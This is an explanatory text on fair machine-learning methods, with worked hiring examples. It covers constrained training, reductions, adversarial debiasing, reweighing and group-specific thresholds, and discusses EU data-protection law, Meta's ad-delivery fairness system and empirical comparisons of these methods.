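EU equality law also covers both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. An organisation can justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. But a developer first has to find out whether a practice disadvantages a group, and data protection law can make this difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to use.

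In its original form, the EU's AI Act made an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

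In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". Before the amended Act came into force in July 2026, Parliament and the Council both pressed to keep the stricter test.

The exception covers detecting and correcting bias, so it supports using ethnicity to measure a model's error rates or to constrain its training, but it would not readily support asking every future applicant for their ethnicity to apply a different threshold. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to recheck the model later, when the applicants may have changed.

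## Training under a fairness constraint

Once a developer has chosen a fairness criterion, training can enforce it directly. The algorithm looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the labels, but only among rules that keep the difference between groups within a stated limit.

### A price on the difference between groups

Take equal opportunity as the criterion. Let err(f) be the error rate of a rule f on the recorded labels, and gap(f) the absolute difference between the two groups' true positive rates. The constrained problem is:

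minimise err(f), subject to gap(f) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the violation to the quantity the algorithm minimises:

L(f, λ) = err(f) + λ × (gap(f) − ε)

This expression is the Lagrangian. The number λ, which cannot be negative, is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how much the gap between groups counts relative to error. At λ = 0.1, each percentage point of gap adds as much to the expression as a tenth of a percentage point of error.

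With a fairness penalty, the developer fixes λ before training. To enforce a constraint, the algorithm has to find λ itself, raising it while the gap exceeds ε and lowering it, to zero if possible, while the gap is below ε.

In the hiring example, the rule that rejects everyone in B has a recorded error of 0.2125. Its true positive rate is 0.8 in A (600 of the 750 people with positive labels) and 0 in B, so the gap is 0.8. The correct rule has a recorded error of 0.2375 and accepts 100 of the 125 people in B with positive labels, which is also 0.8, so it has no gap. With ε set to zero, the totals at two different prices are:

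| Rule | Recorded error | Gap | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all of B | 0.2125 | 0.8 | 0.2285 | 0.2525 |
| Accept all passers (correct rule) | 0.2375 | 0 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |

The two totals are equal when 0.8λ = 0.025, so the algorithm chooses the correct rule whenever λ is above 0.03125. This is a low threshold, equivalent to accepting 50 extra recorded errors among 2,000 applicants to close a gap of 80 points. The constraint recovers the correct rule from biased labels here because the managers misjudged B's passers and failers at the same rate, which an employer can't count on.

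A fixed penalty is hard to choose without testing it. At λ = 0.03 the employer would see no change, but at λ = 0.032 the gap would disappear. The right penalty also depends on the fairness criterion. Under demographic parity, the first rule has a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the break-even value of λ is 0.05. With more features, the gap would usually shrink more gradually as λ rose, but the developer would still have to train the model several times to learn what gap each penalty produces.

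### Smooth substitutes for the gap

With only four kinds of applicant, a person can compare all the rules by hand. Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, and most models learn by gradient descent. The algorithm works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

A true positive rate gives this method no useful gradient, because it counts yes/no decisions. Suppose a suitable applicant from B has a score of 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5. Raising the score to 0.49 moves it closer to the threshold but changes no decision, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. When the score crosses 0.5, the rate jumps by 1/125. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute for the gap, as it does for the error rate.

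Zafar and colleagues' *Fairness Constraints* uses a covariance. Let dᵢ be person i's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the accepting side and negative on the other. Let zᵢ be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, with average z̄. The constraint is:

| (1/n) × [ (z₁ − z̄)d₁ + (z₂ − z̄)d₂ + … + (zₙ − z̄)dₙ ] | ≤ c

For a linear classifier, each example's distance from the boundary changes smoothly with the weights, so standard software can solve the problem. With two groups, a covariance of zero means that both groups have the same average distance from the boundary.

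Donini and colleagues do something similar for equal opportunity, requiring people with positive labels to have the same average score in both groups. For a linear score, this becomes a single equation for the weights. Suppose the score is w₁ × test points + w₂ × years of experience, and that A's positively labelled applicants average 2 more test points and 1 year less experience than B's. The averages match only if 2w₁ − w₂ = 0, so a year of experience must count twice as much as a test point.

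Both substitutes are weak because equal averages do not guarantee equal rates. If half of A is at distance +1 and half at −1, the average is 0 and the classifier accepts 50%. If a fifth of B is at +4 and the rest at −1, the average is again 0, but the classifier accepts only 20%. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, make a similar criticism of this whole family of methods. They note that the guarantees typically need strong assumptions about how the data are distributed, and that each method works only with particular kinds of classifier.

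The proxy-Lagrangian method in Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, uses a smooth substitute for the gap only where it needs one, to update the model's parameters. It updates λ using the real gap, counted from actual decisions. In the example above, the smooth gap would be 0 while the counted gap was 30 points, so λ would keep rising, but this would change nothing because the smooth gap is already 0. The method does help when the substitute moves in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount.

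### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues avoid the gradient of the gap altogether. They turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others, and many existing algorithms can already solve problems of that kind. They describe the process as a game between two players. One picks the classifier and tries to make the Lagrangian small, and the other sets the multipliers and tries to make it large. The algorithm runs as follows:

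1. Give every limit the same multiplier. Each limit comes in a pair, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low, so equal multipliers cancel out and the first round is plain error minimisation.
2. Convert the multipliers into a cost for accepting or rejecting each person in the training data.
3. Train a classifier to minimise the total cost.
4. Average all the classifiers so far, and all the multipliers so far. Check how much either player could still gain by switching to something else, and stop if the answer is below a set tolerance.
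5. Otherwise, raise the multipliers on the limits that the latest classifier broke, lower them on the limits it met with room to spare, and return to step 2. A cap keeps the multipliers from growing without end.

The hiring example illustrates the second step. Count each recorded mistake as 1, and suppose A's true positive rate is too far above B's. Only 125 people in B have positive labels, so accepting one of them raises B's rate by 1/125. With 2,000 applicants in total, this lowers the fairness penalty by the equivalent of 2,000λ/125 = 16λ mistakes. Accepting one of the 750 people in A with positive labels widens the gap and raises the penalty by 2,000λ/750, or about 2.7λ.

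At λ = 0.05, accepting one of B's positively labelled applicants therefore lowers the fairness penalty by 0.8. Accepting all of B's passers still contradicts 150 negative labels, but the lower penalty brings the total of mistakes and penalty to 150 − 100 × 0.8 = 70, which is less than the 100 for rejecting them. Accepting A's passers now gives a total of 230 instead of 150, still far below the 600 for rejecting them. The new classifier is therefore the correct rule. If λ ever rose above 0.28, accepting B's passers and rejecting A's would give the lowest total. The gap would then be just as large in the other direction, and the following rounds would bring λ back down.

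Now suppose the employer tolerates a gap of 0.2. No value of the penalty produces exactly that gap, because the algorithm rejects all of B's passers when the penalty is below 0.03125 and accepts all of them when it is above. The first rule exceeds the limit by 0.6, which raises the penalty, and the correct rule is 0.2 under the limit, which lowers it. Over many rounds, these changes balance when the algorithm produces the first rule in a quarter of the rounds and the correct rule in the rest.

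The final classifier is that mixture, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant and uses its decision. A passer from B therefore has a 75% chance of acceptance. The average gap is 0.2 and the recorded error is 23.125%, lower than the correct rule's. Randomising allows the algorithm to use up the tolerance exactly.

The randomness is also the feature an applicant would find hardest to accept. Two people from B with identical files could get different answers, and the employer's only explanation would be a random number. For people who want a single fixed classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of weights on the fairness constraint and keeping the classifier with the preferred balance of error and gap. This is practical for two groups, where demographic parity requires searching over only one weight. With four groups, demographic parity requires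 three weights and equalised odds requires six, which they consider too computationally demanding.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, the mixture's error on new people is close to the lowest error that any mixture of the allowed classifiers could achieve within the limits, and that its violations exceed the limits only slightly. For most kinds of classifier, the part of the excess due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Another part is roughly 1 divided by the cap on the multipliers. A cap of 10 therefore allows an excess of about 10 percentage points, and a developer who needs a tight limit has to set a high cap.

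The guarantee assumes that the third step always finds the classifier that minimizes the objective. This is trivial in the hiring example, but nobody can be sure of it for a neural network. The method also cannot enforce calibration, because calibration compares groups of people with the same score, and those groups change whenever the classifier does. If a developer imposes criteria that contradict each other, the guarantee becomes empty.

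Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm with logistic regression and with boosted decision trees, on four sets of records:

| Data | Examples | What the model predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, or sex and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school study | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
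| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious job | Sex |

The experiments used 75% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, and varied the permitted gap from 0.001 to 0.1. Nearly every method tested, including simpler ones that change the data or the thresholds, removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, which had the largest relative rise in error. The paper's own algorithm matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty.

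The finished classifier does not need the protected attribute, which is an advantage for an organisation that is not allowed to ask applicants about it. In these experiments, though, the researchers included the attribute among the features so that all the methods had the same information. A lender that has to leave it out might lose more accuracy to reach the same gap between groups.

### Training against an adversary

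Adversarial debiasing enforces a fairness criterion through a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor to match the labels while training an adversary to predict the person's group from the predictor's output. If even a good adversary predicts the group no better with the output than without it, the output carries no information about the group.

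The adversary's inputs and training examples determine the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the model's prediction. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label, so the prediction helps it infer a person's group only by adding information that the label doesn't provide. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with positive labels.

Let L_P be the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's, and let g and h be the gradients of these losses with respect to the predictor's weights. Ordinary training would move the weights in the direction opposite to g. Zhang and colleagues move them opposite to:

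g − (the part of g that lies along h) − α × h

The middle term removes any part of the step that would make the adversary's task easier. The last term makes the task harder, and α sets how strongly. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0). The part of g along h is (2, 0). Subtracting it from g leaves (0, 1), and subtracting α × h then gives (−α, 1). The algorithm therefore lowers the second weight, as it would for accuracy alone. Accuracy alone would also lower the first weight, but the algorithm raises it by an amount proportional to α because lowering it would help the adversary.

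In an artificial test, the features were a person's group r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that averaged one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary model learned to score people by roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would have left u as a proxy for group. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u. It also marks everyone in group 1 down for belonging to it, which an American employer could probably not defend under the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex.

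The main test used the Adult data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with equalised odds between women and men as the criterion. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates on the test data were:

| | Women, ordinary | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

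The remaining differences between women and men were not statistically significant, so the method worked by its own standard. But it closed the gap in false negatives almost entirely by missing more high-earning men. The ordinary model correctly identified 325 of the 590 women with high incomes, and the adversarially trained one identified 327. For men, the number fell from 2,062 to 1,840 out of 3,256. If a high predicted income led to a loan, two more high-earning women would get one and 222 high-earning men would lose theirs. Fairness researchers call this levelling down, and a constraint on the difference between two rates does not prevent it.

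The number of low-income women the model classed as high earners rose from 120 to 313. This may benefit them if the decision is whether to offer a job interview, but not if it is whether to offer a loan they cannot repay.

Adversarial training can also be unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that their first attempts got stuck at models closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They fixed this by increasing α with the square root of the number of training steps, while shrinking the predictor's step size to prevent divergence. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and it diverges quickly with bad settings. Their proof that the method reaches the chosen criterion assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a simple curved shape, which neural networks generally lack.

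An adversary may fail to infer the group because the predictions carry no information about it, but it may also fail because it is too simple or has not trained for long enough. A developer should therefore measure the gap directly, on data that neither model has seen, instead of relying on the adversary's loss.

The method suits neural networks because it fits into ordinary gradient training and doesn't require yes/no outputs. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. For the analogy "he is to she as doctor is to", the closest matches in the original vectors were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After adversarial training, "nurse" was still first, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" came next.

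### Whether the constraint holds for new people

A model that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on the next batch of applicants, even if they come from the same population. One reason is that fairness criteria divide the data into small groups. The employer has 2,000 files, but B's true positive rate depends on only 125 of them.

Suppose a rule accepts exactly 80% of positively labelled people in both groups across the whole population. In a sample with 750 such people from A and 125 from B, the standard error of the gap is

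√(0.8 × 0.2/750 + 0.8 × 0.2/125) ≈ 0.039

so about one sample in twenty would show a gap of more than 7.6 percentage points by chance. If the employer required a gap below 1 point on these files, training would spend much of its effort removing noise, and the gap would reappear with new applicants. With only 10 positively labelled people in the smaller group, as might happen for disabled women over 50, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 25 points.

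Agarwal and colleagues account for this uncertainty by loosening each limit more when it applies to fewer people. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many people. They would need to come mainly from the smaller group, where they are hardest to find, because collecting more files from A would hardly help.

Large neural networks can memorise their training data. A network that reproduces every training label has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. The multipliers drop to zero and the constraint has no influence on training. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and training has not discouraged it from making more of them in one group.

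A network that reproduced the hiring labels would still violate demographic parity, because it would accept 50% of A and 25% of B. But a network could close that gap by memorising another 125 individuals from B to accept, without learning anything that applies to other members of B.

Another paper by Cotter and colleagues, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), proposes training the model's parameters on one part of the data and adjusting the multipliers according to the gap in the other. Memorising the first part does not close the gap in the second, so the penalty stays high until the model reduces the gap for people it wasn't trained on. The drawback is that each part is smaller, which hurts most in the group that already had too little data.

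None of this protects against a change of population, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested their chest X-ray models at other hospitals. An organisation whose applicants change over time has to keep measuring the gap after deployment and correct it when it appears.

### Meta's system for housing adverts

Meta built a system of this kind for adverts on Facebook and Instagram. An advertiser chooses whom an advert may reach, but Meta's algorithms decide which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click. Those predictions can skew the audience by race or sex even when the advertiser has targeted everyone. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled at the same time. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. According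 to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the system launched for American housing adverts in January 2023.

The target compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighted by how many adverts they saw. The actual audience is the people who were shown the advert in question, again counted by impressions, meaning each time the advert appears. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

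variance = ½ × ( |eligible share − actual share| for each group, added up )

If the eligible audience is half men and half women and the actual one is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the audiences to match. Requiring them to match is close to demographic parity within the eligible audience. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note that it could also count as equal opportunity if people who fit the advertiser's criteria are considered qualified to see the advert.

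Meta chooses each advert a user sees through an automatic auction. The system changes a housing advert's chance of winning by multiplying its bid. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, determines when to do this. The controller's inputs are a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction of the advert's current imbalance for each group. It can raise the bid or leave it alone, and one version can also lower it.

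If an advert has reached too few men and the next batch of impressions goes to 30 men and 20 women, the controller earns a reward of 30 − 20 = 10 points. Meta trains separate controllers for sex and race on past data and combines them with fixed rules. Timmaraju and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because the feedback arrives late, in batches and with noise added deliberately. The bid adjustment works roughly like a Lagrange multiplier, giving more weight to whichever group is behind, but it responds to live delivery rather than to a gap measured once in a training sample.

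The controller never receives an individual's race or sex. For measurement, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes using census statistics. It adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out a particular person's race from them. These protections make the measurement less accurate, and errors in the estimates of race could hide part of a real imbalance.

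The settlement limits how many housing adverts may miss the target. An outside firm, Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department accepted, checks the figures every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024:

| Share of housing adverts within the limit | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions, sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
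| 300 or more impressions, sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more impressions, race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more impressions, race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex, up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, sex, up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, race, up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 impressions, race, up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

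Meta met every target, and by a wider margin than in late 2023, when Guidehouse found that 81.3% of adverts with 300 or more impressions were within the 10% limit for race. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, so it could check Meta's arithmetic more easily than the counts themselves.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying adverts. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject unlabelled housing adverts, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead. Each advert ran for a day on a $20 budget and targeted audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex.

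The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Outsiders cannot see Meta's figure for the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average, so their low variance is not conclusive. There is still good evidence that the system does something, because it made audiences much more consistent. The hair advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, and 43–44% Black in all three runs with it.

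Across all 36 pairs, switching the system on also reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised advertisers' cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. In four of the six comparisons by race or sex for the hair advert, both groups saw the advert less, which is another case of levelling down. Imana and colleagues divided an advertiser's budget differently and reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system did, so fairness does not seem to require this loss.

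The settlement's target has other gaps. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts every advert equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political adverts, for which Meta publishes spending and reach, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could exempt the largest 19%, with about four fifths of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race. Nobody has shown that Meta has done this, but Guidehouse's compliance figures would not reveal it.

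Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as an employment or credit advert, the audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result with the system off. This suggests that Meta applies a looser limit without court oversight, but they tested only one advert, so it is weak evidence about job adverts in general.

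The Justice Department's online summary of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the most recent revised in December 2024. The settlement had a four-year term, and when the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system running after the term ends, and it is unclear whether Meta has done so. A new settlement of this kind seems unlikely for now because the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact liability.

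## Reweighting the data or adjusting the thresholds

An organisation that cannot rewrite its training procedure can still change the training data, or the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Both methods need only a few lines of code. Researchers have spent years trying to improve on them, but in a comparison of 11,000 models, adjusting the thresholds did at least as well as any other method.

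### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight, which sets how much an error on that example costs. They call the method reweighing. The weight compares how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated with how common it actually is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

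In the hiring example, 25% of the files come from B, and 43.75% of all files have positive labels. If group and label were unrelated, 10.9% of all files would be files from B with positive labels. The actual share is 6.25%, so each of these files gets a weight of 1.75.

| Files | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 750 | 0.875 | 656.25 |
| A, negative | 750 | 1.125 | 843.75 |
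| B, positive | 125 | 1.75 | 218.75 |
| B, negative | 375 | 0.75 | 281.25 |

After weighting, 43.75% of each group is positive. Rejecting B's passers now contradicts 100 positive labels with a total weight of 175, while accepting them contradicts 150 negative labels with a total weight of 112.5. The model therefore accepts them. Its other decisions stay the same, so it has learned the correct rule.

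Training uses the group to set the weights, but the finished model can make predictions without it. Suppose the employer deletes the group column but keeps the column for the club that most of B belongs to. Among the 230 club members who passed, the positive labels now have a total weight of 161 and the negative ones 96.75, so the model accepts these members too.

The method also works under heavy bias. With weights recalculated from the labels at each level of bias, the model keeps accepting B's passers until the managers misjudge about 95% of B's suitable applicants, compared with 37.5% under plain error minimisation. Blum and Stangl study a variant that raises the weight of only B's positive labels, until B has the same weighted share of positives as A. In the example, that weight would be 3.

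However, if the managers had been right about B, the weights would be the same, and the employer would accept 250 passers from B, 150 of them unsuitable. Reweighing removes the whole association between group and label, as if all of it were error. Kamiran and Calders describe a case where this assumption is plausible, in which researchers survey patients in different regions and the one working around Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. A model trained on the raw answers would predict more anxiety among people in Eindhoven.

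Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they call massaging. A model first ranks everyone by how likely they are to have a positive label. The method then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group as negative, until the groups have equal rates of positive labels. In the hiring example, this changes 94 labels in each group. B's passers end up with 194 positive labels and 56 negative ones, so the model accepts them. But A's labels were all correct, so massaging introduces 94 errors there.

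If a learning algorithm can't handle weights, one can instead duplicate some examples and drop others. Kamiran and Calders had more success when they duplicated and dropped borderline cases than when they chose at random. They tested this "preferential sampling" by predicting who had a high income from US census records. A decision tree predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Deleting sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling reduced it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging did about as well, and reweighing did somewhat worse.

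These methods control the gap only indirectly, by removing the association from the training data and relying on the improvement to carry over to new people. Reweighing may achieve little if a large network has memorised every training label, because there are no training errors for the weights to multiply.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The other approach is to train a model as usual and adjust its decisions afterwards. In the hiring example, a model trained on the managers' verdicts learns accurate scores for those verdicts: 0.8 for A's passers, 0.2 for A's failers, 0.4 for B's passers and 0.1 for B's failers. A single threshold of 0.5 rejects all of B. Lowering B's threshold to 0.3 lets in B's passers, who include 100 of the 125 people in B with positive labels. That is a true positive rate of 0.8, the same as in A, so equal opportunity holds.

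Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 would give the same result here, but 0.3 is also the one that reweighing implies. With B's weights, accepting someone with score q has a lower expected weighted error than rejecting them when 1.75 × q exceeds 0.75 × (1 − q), that is, when q is above 0.3. For A, the equivalent threshold is 0.5625. Reweighing therefore amounts to setting group thresholds before training when the model has the group column and learns every score exactly. The two methods differ when the model lacks the group column or learns the scores imperfectly.

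Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose the thresholds for any score. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, a group's true and false positive rates both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the group's ROC curve, and each threshold is a point on it. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for each group, so the chosen points must be at the same height on their curves. If the curves are continuous, such points always exist, and a quick search finds the pair with the lowest loss.

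Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the true and false positive rates must both match, so the groups need to share a point on their ROC curves. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier rejects everyone or accepts everyone. In the example, the threshold of 0.3 gives B a false positive rate of 0.4 (150 of 375), compared with 0.2 in A, and the only pairs of thresholds that match both rates are those that reject everyone or accept everyone.

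The employer can solve this by randomising between thresholds, which lets it reach any point below a group's curve, including points on the other group's curve. To satisfy equalised odds on the recorded labels with the least loss, the employer would keep B's threshold at 0.3 and make the decisions about A worse. It would accept 700 of A's 750 passers and 200 of its 750 failers, chosen at random. This gives A a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4, the same as B's. The result is absurd, because B's real false positive rate is 0.2, and only the managers' mistakes make it look like 0.4.

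When scores are finely graded, the randomness can be limited to people whose scores fall between two cut-offs. Everyone above the upper cut-off gets a favourable decision, and everyone below the lower one gets an unfavourable decision.

The method needs scores and works badly if a vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions. The model in the example rejects everyone in B, so the employer can't tell those who pass from those who fail. Its best option for equal opportunity would be to accept 400 of B's 500 applicants at random, and half of those accepted would be unsuitable. Kamiran and Calders found the same advantage for scores in the census data. They treated group-specific cut-offs as giving the best result theoretically possible but ruled them out in practice because they thought it contradictory to use someone's sex in a decision that is not supposed to depend on it.

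### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Many papers have reported methods that outperform threshold adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two faults made these comparisons unreliable. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until error rates were exactly equal across groups, but let their own methods leave a small gap, which sacrifices less accuracy. The comparisons also used different underlying models, so a new method could score higher only because its model was better.

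To deal with the unequal gaps, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of threshold adjustment that accepts any tolerance r. It picks a point on or below each group's ROC curve, requires that neither error rate differ by more than r between any two groups, and minimises the total loss from errors. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem, and software typically solves it in seconds. A small tolerance can remove the need for randomness. In the hiring example, a tolerance of 0.2 would let the employer accept all the passers and nobody else.

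They introduced "unprocessing" to deal with the unequal starting points. They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are and allows a comparison with models trained without a fairness constraint. Anyone who thinks a fair model has a better starting point can then adjust the thresholds on that model's scores.

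They used five tasks based on the American Community Survey, which were to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and whether someone had moved house. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. A sixth dataset covered 49,075 people's use of medical services. The protected attribute was race, with four groups in the main census experiments and three in the medical one. They repeated the census experiments with only the two largest groups, which made 11 experiments in all.

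In each experiment they compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 paired these algorithms with five fairness methods. Two of the five changed the data, and the other three, including both versions of the reductions approach by Agarwal and colleagues, constrained the training. Each method produced 50 models with different settings in each experiment, for a total of 11,000 models across all the experiments.

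The procedure had four steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models for the experiment on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess each one on a separate 20%, and select the model with the highest accuracy.
3. On the same 20%, adjust that model's thresholds for every tolerance from zero up to its own gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

In every experiment, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model gave at least as much accuracy as any other method did at the same gap, within statistical error.

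The most accurate model used gradient boosting in all five main census experiments, but in three of them it also used a fairness method. Those methods had apparently produced better scores, perhaps because some use far more computing time. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithms took 10 to 100 times as long to train as gradient boosting alone. A developer who wants the best starting point might therefore include fairness methods in the search and still use thresholds to set the final gap.

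Some of the experiments are weak evidence because the gap was small to begin with. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 in four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 in two of them. The tests with four groups are more convincing. In the income task, the most accurate model started with a gap of 0.38, compared with 0.16 for two groups.

### Why thresholds can be enough

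A result that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 makes this finding less surprising. If a model's score is ideal, meaning that it equals the fraction of positive labels among people with the same features and group, then a classifier that satisfies equalised odds can do no better by using the other features directly than by using only score and group. This is because any such classifier, however complicated, can be replaced by one that picks, for each new applicant, a random person from the same group with the same score and copies the original classifier's decision about that person. Since people with the same ideal score are equally likely to have a positive label, the copied decisions have the same error rates in each group as the original ones.

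Real scores are not ideal, and Hardt and colleagues also bounded the extra loss this can cause. If the real score's true and false positive rates differ from the ideal score's by at most d, in every group and at every threshold, the extra loss is at most 2√2 × d. A difference of 2 percentage points could therefore reduce accuracy by up to 5.7 points, so the guarantee is loose unless the scores are very good.

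Cruz and Hardt suspect that gradient boosting gets close to ideal scores on large tables of data. It may not on small ones, and the results for the medical dataset were much less precise. They did not test images or text, where a model's scores could be further from ideal. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which threshold adjustment is far from the best method, although Cruz and Hardt found no such case among the 11,000 models.

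The comparison also measured accuracy and fairness against recorded labels. In *ABCFair*, a benchmark for fairness methods, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) object to this practice in general, because removing bias from predictions lowers their accuracy on biased labels. *Unprocessing* shows how to get the highest accuracy on recorded labels for a given gap, but in the hiring example the rule with the highest accuracy on those labels rejects all of B. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) found that the performance of many fair classifiers varied widely when researchers added label bias to the training data or removed members of a group. A ranking of methods on ordinary data may therefore not hold on badly biased data.

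Cruz and Hardt assumed that the organisation knows everyone's group when it makes a decision. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) removes the need for this by training a model to predict group and label together, then using the predicted probabilities to adjust decisions. In the hiring example, 200 of the 230 club members who passed are from B, so a member who passed has an 87% chance of belonging to B, and the adjustment would treat them mostly as a member of B. The 30 members from A would benefit too, and people from B who passed but aren't in the club would benefit less. An organisation would still need some records of people's groups to train the model.

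### Later tests

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the threshold tool in Fairlearn, a widely used software package, on eight tasks. The main test aimed for demographic parity. The tool improved only nine of the 14 models that began with a gap above 20 percentage points, and worsened three of the four that began with a gap below 5 points.

Most of the failures had ordinary causes. The test data for predicting reoffending contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The measured gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so a handful of people determined it. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 models improved.

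The remaining failure was a random forest predicting students' results. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The model had memorised those records, so its scores for them were far more extreme than its scores for new students. The gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. Setting the thresholds on records kept out of training reduced it to 0.7. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data for this step, which may be one reason their results were so consistent.

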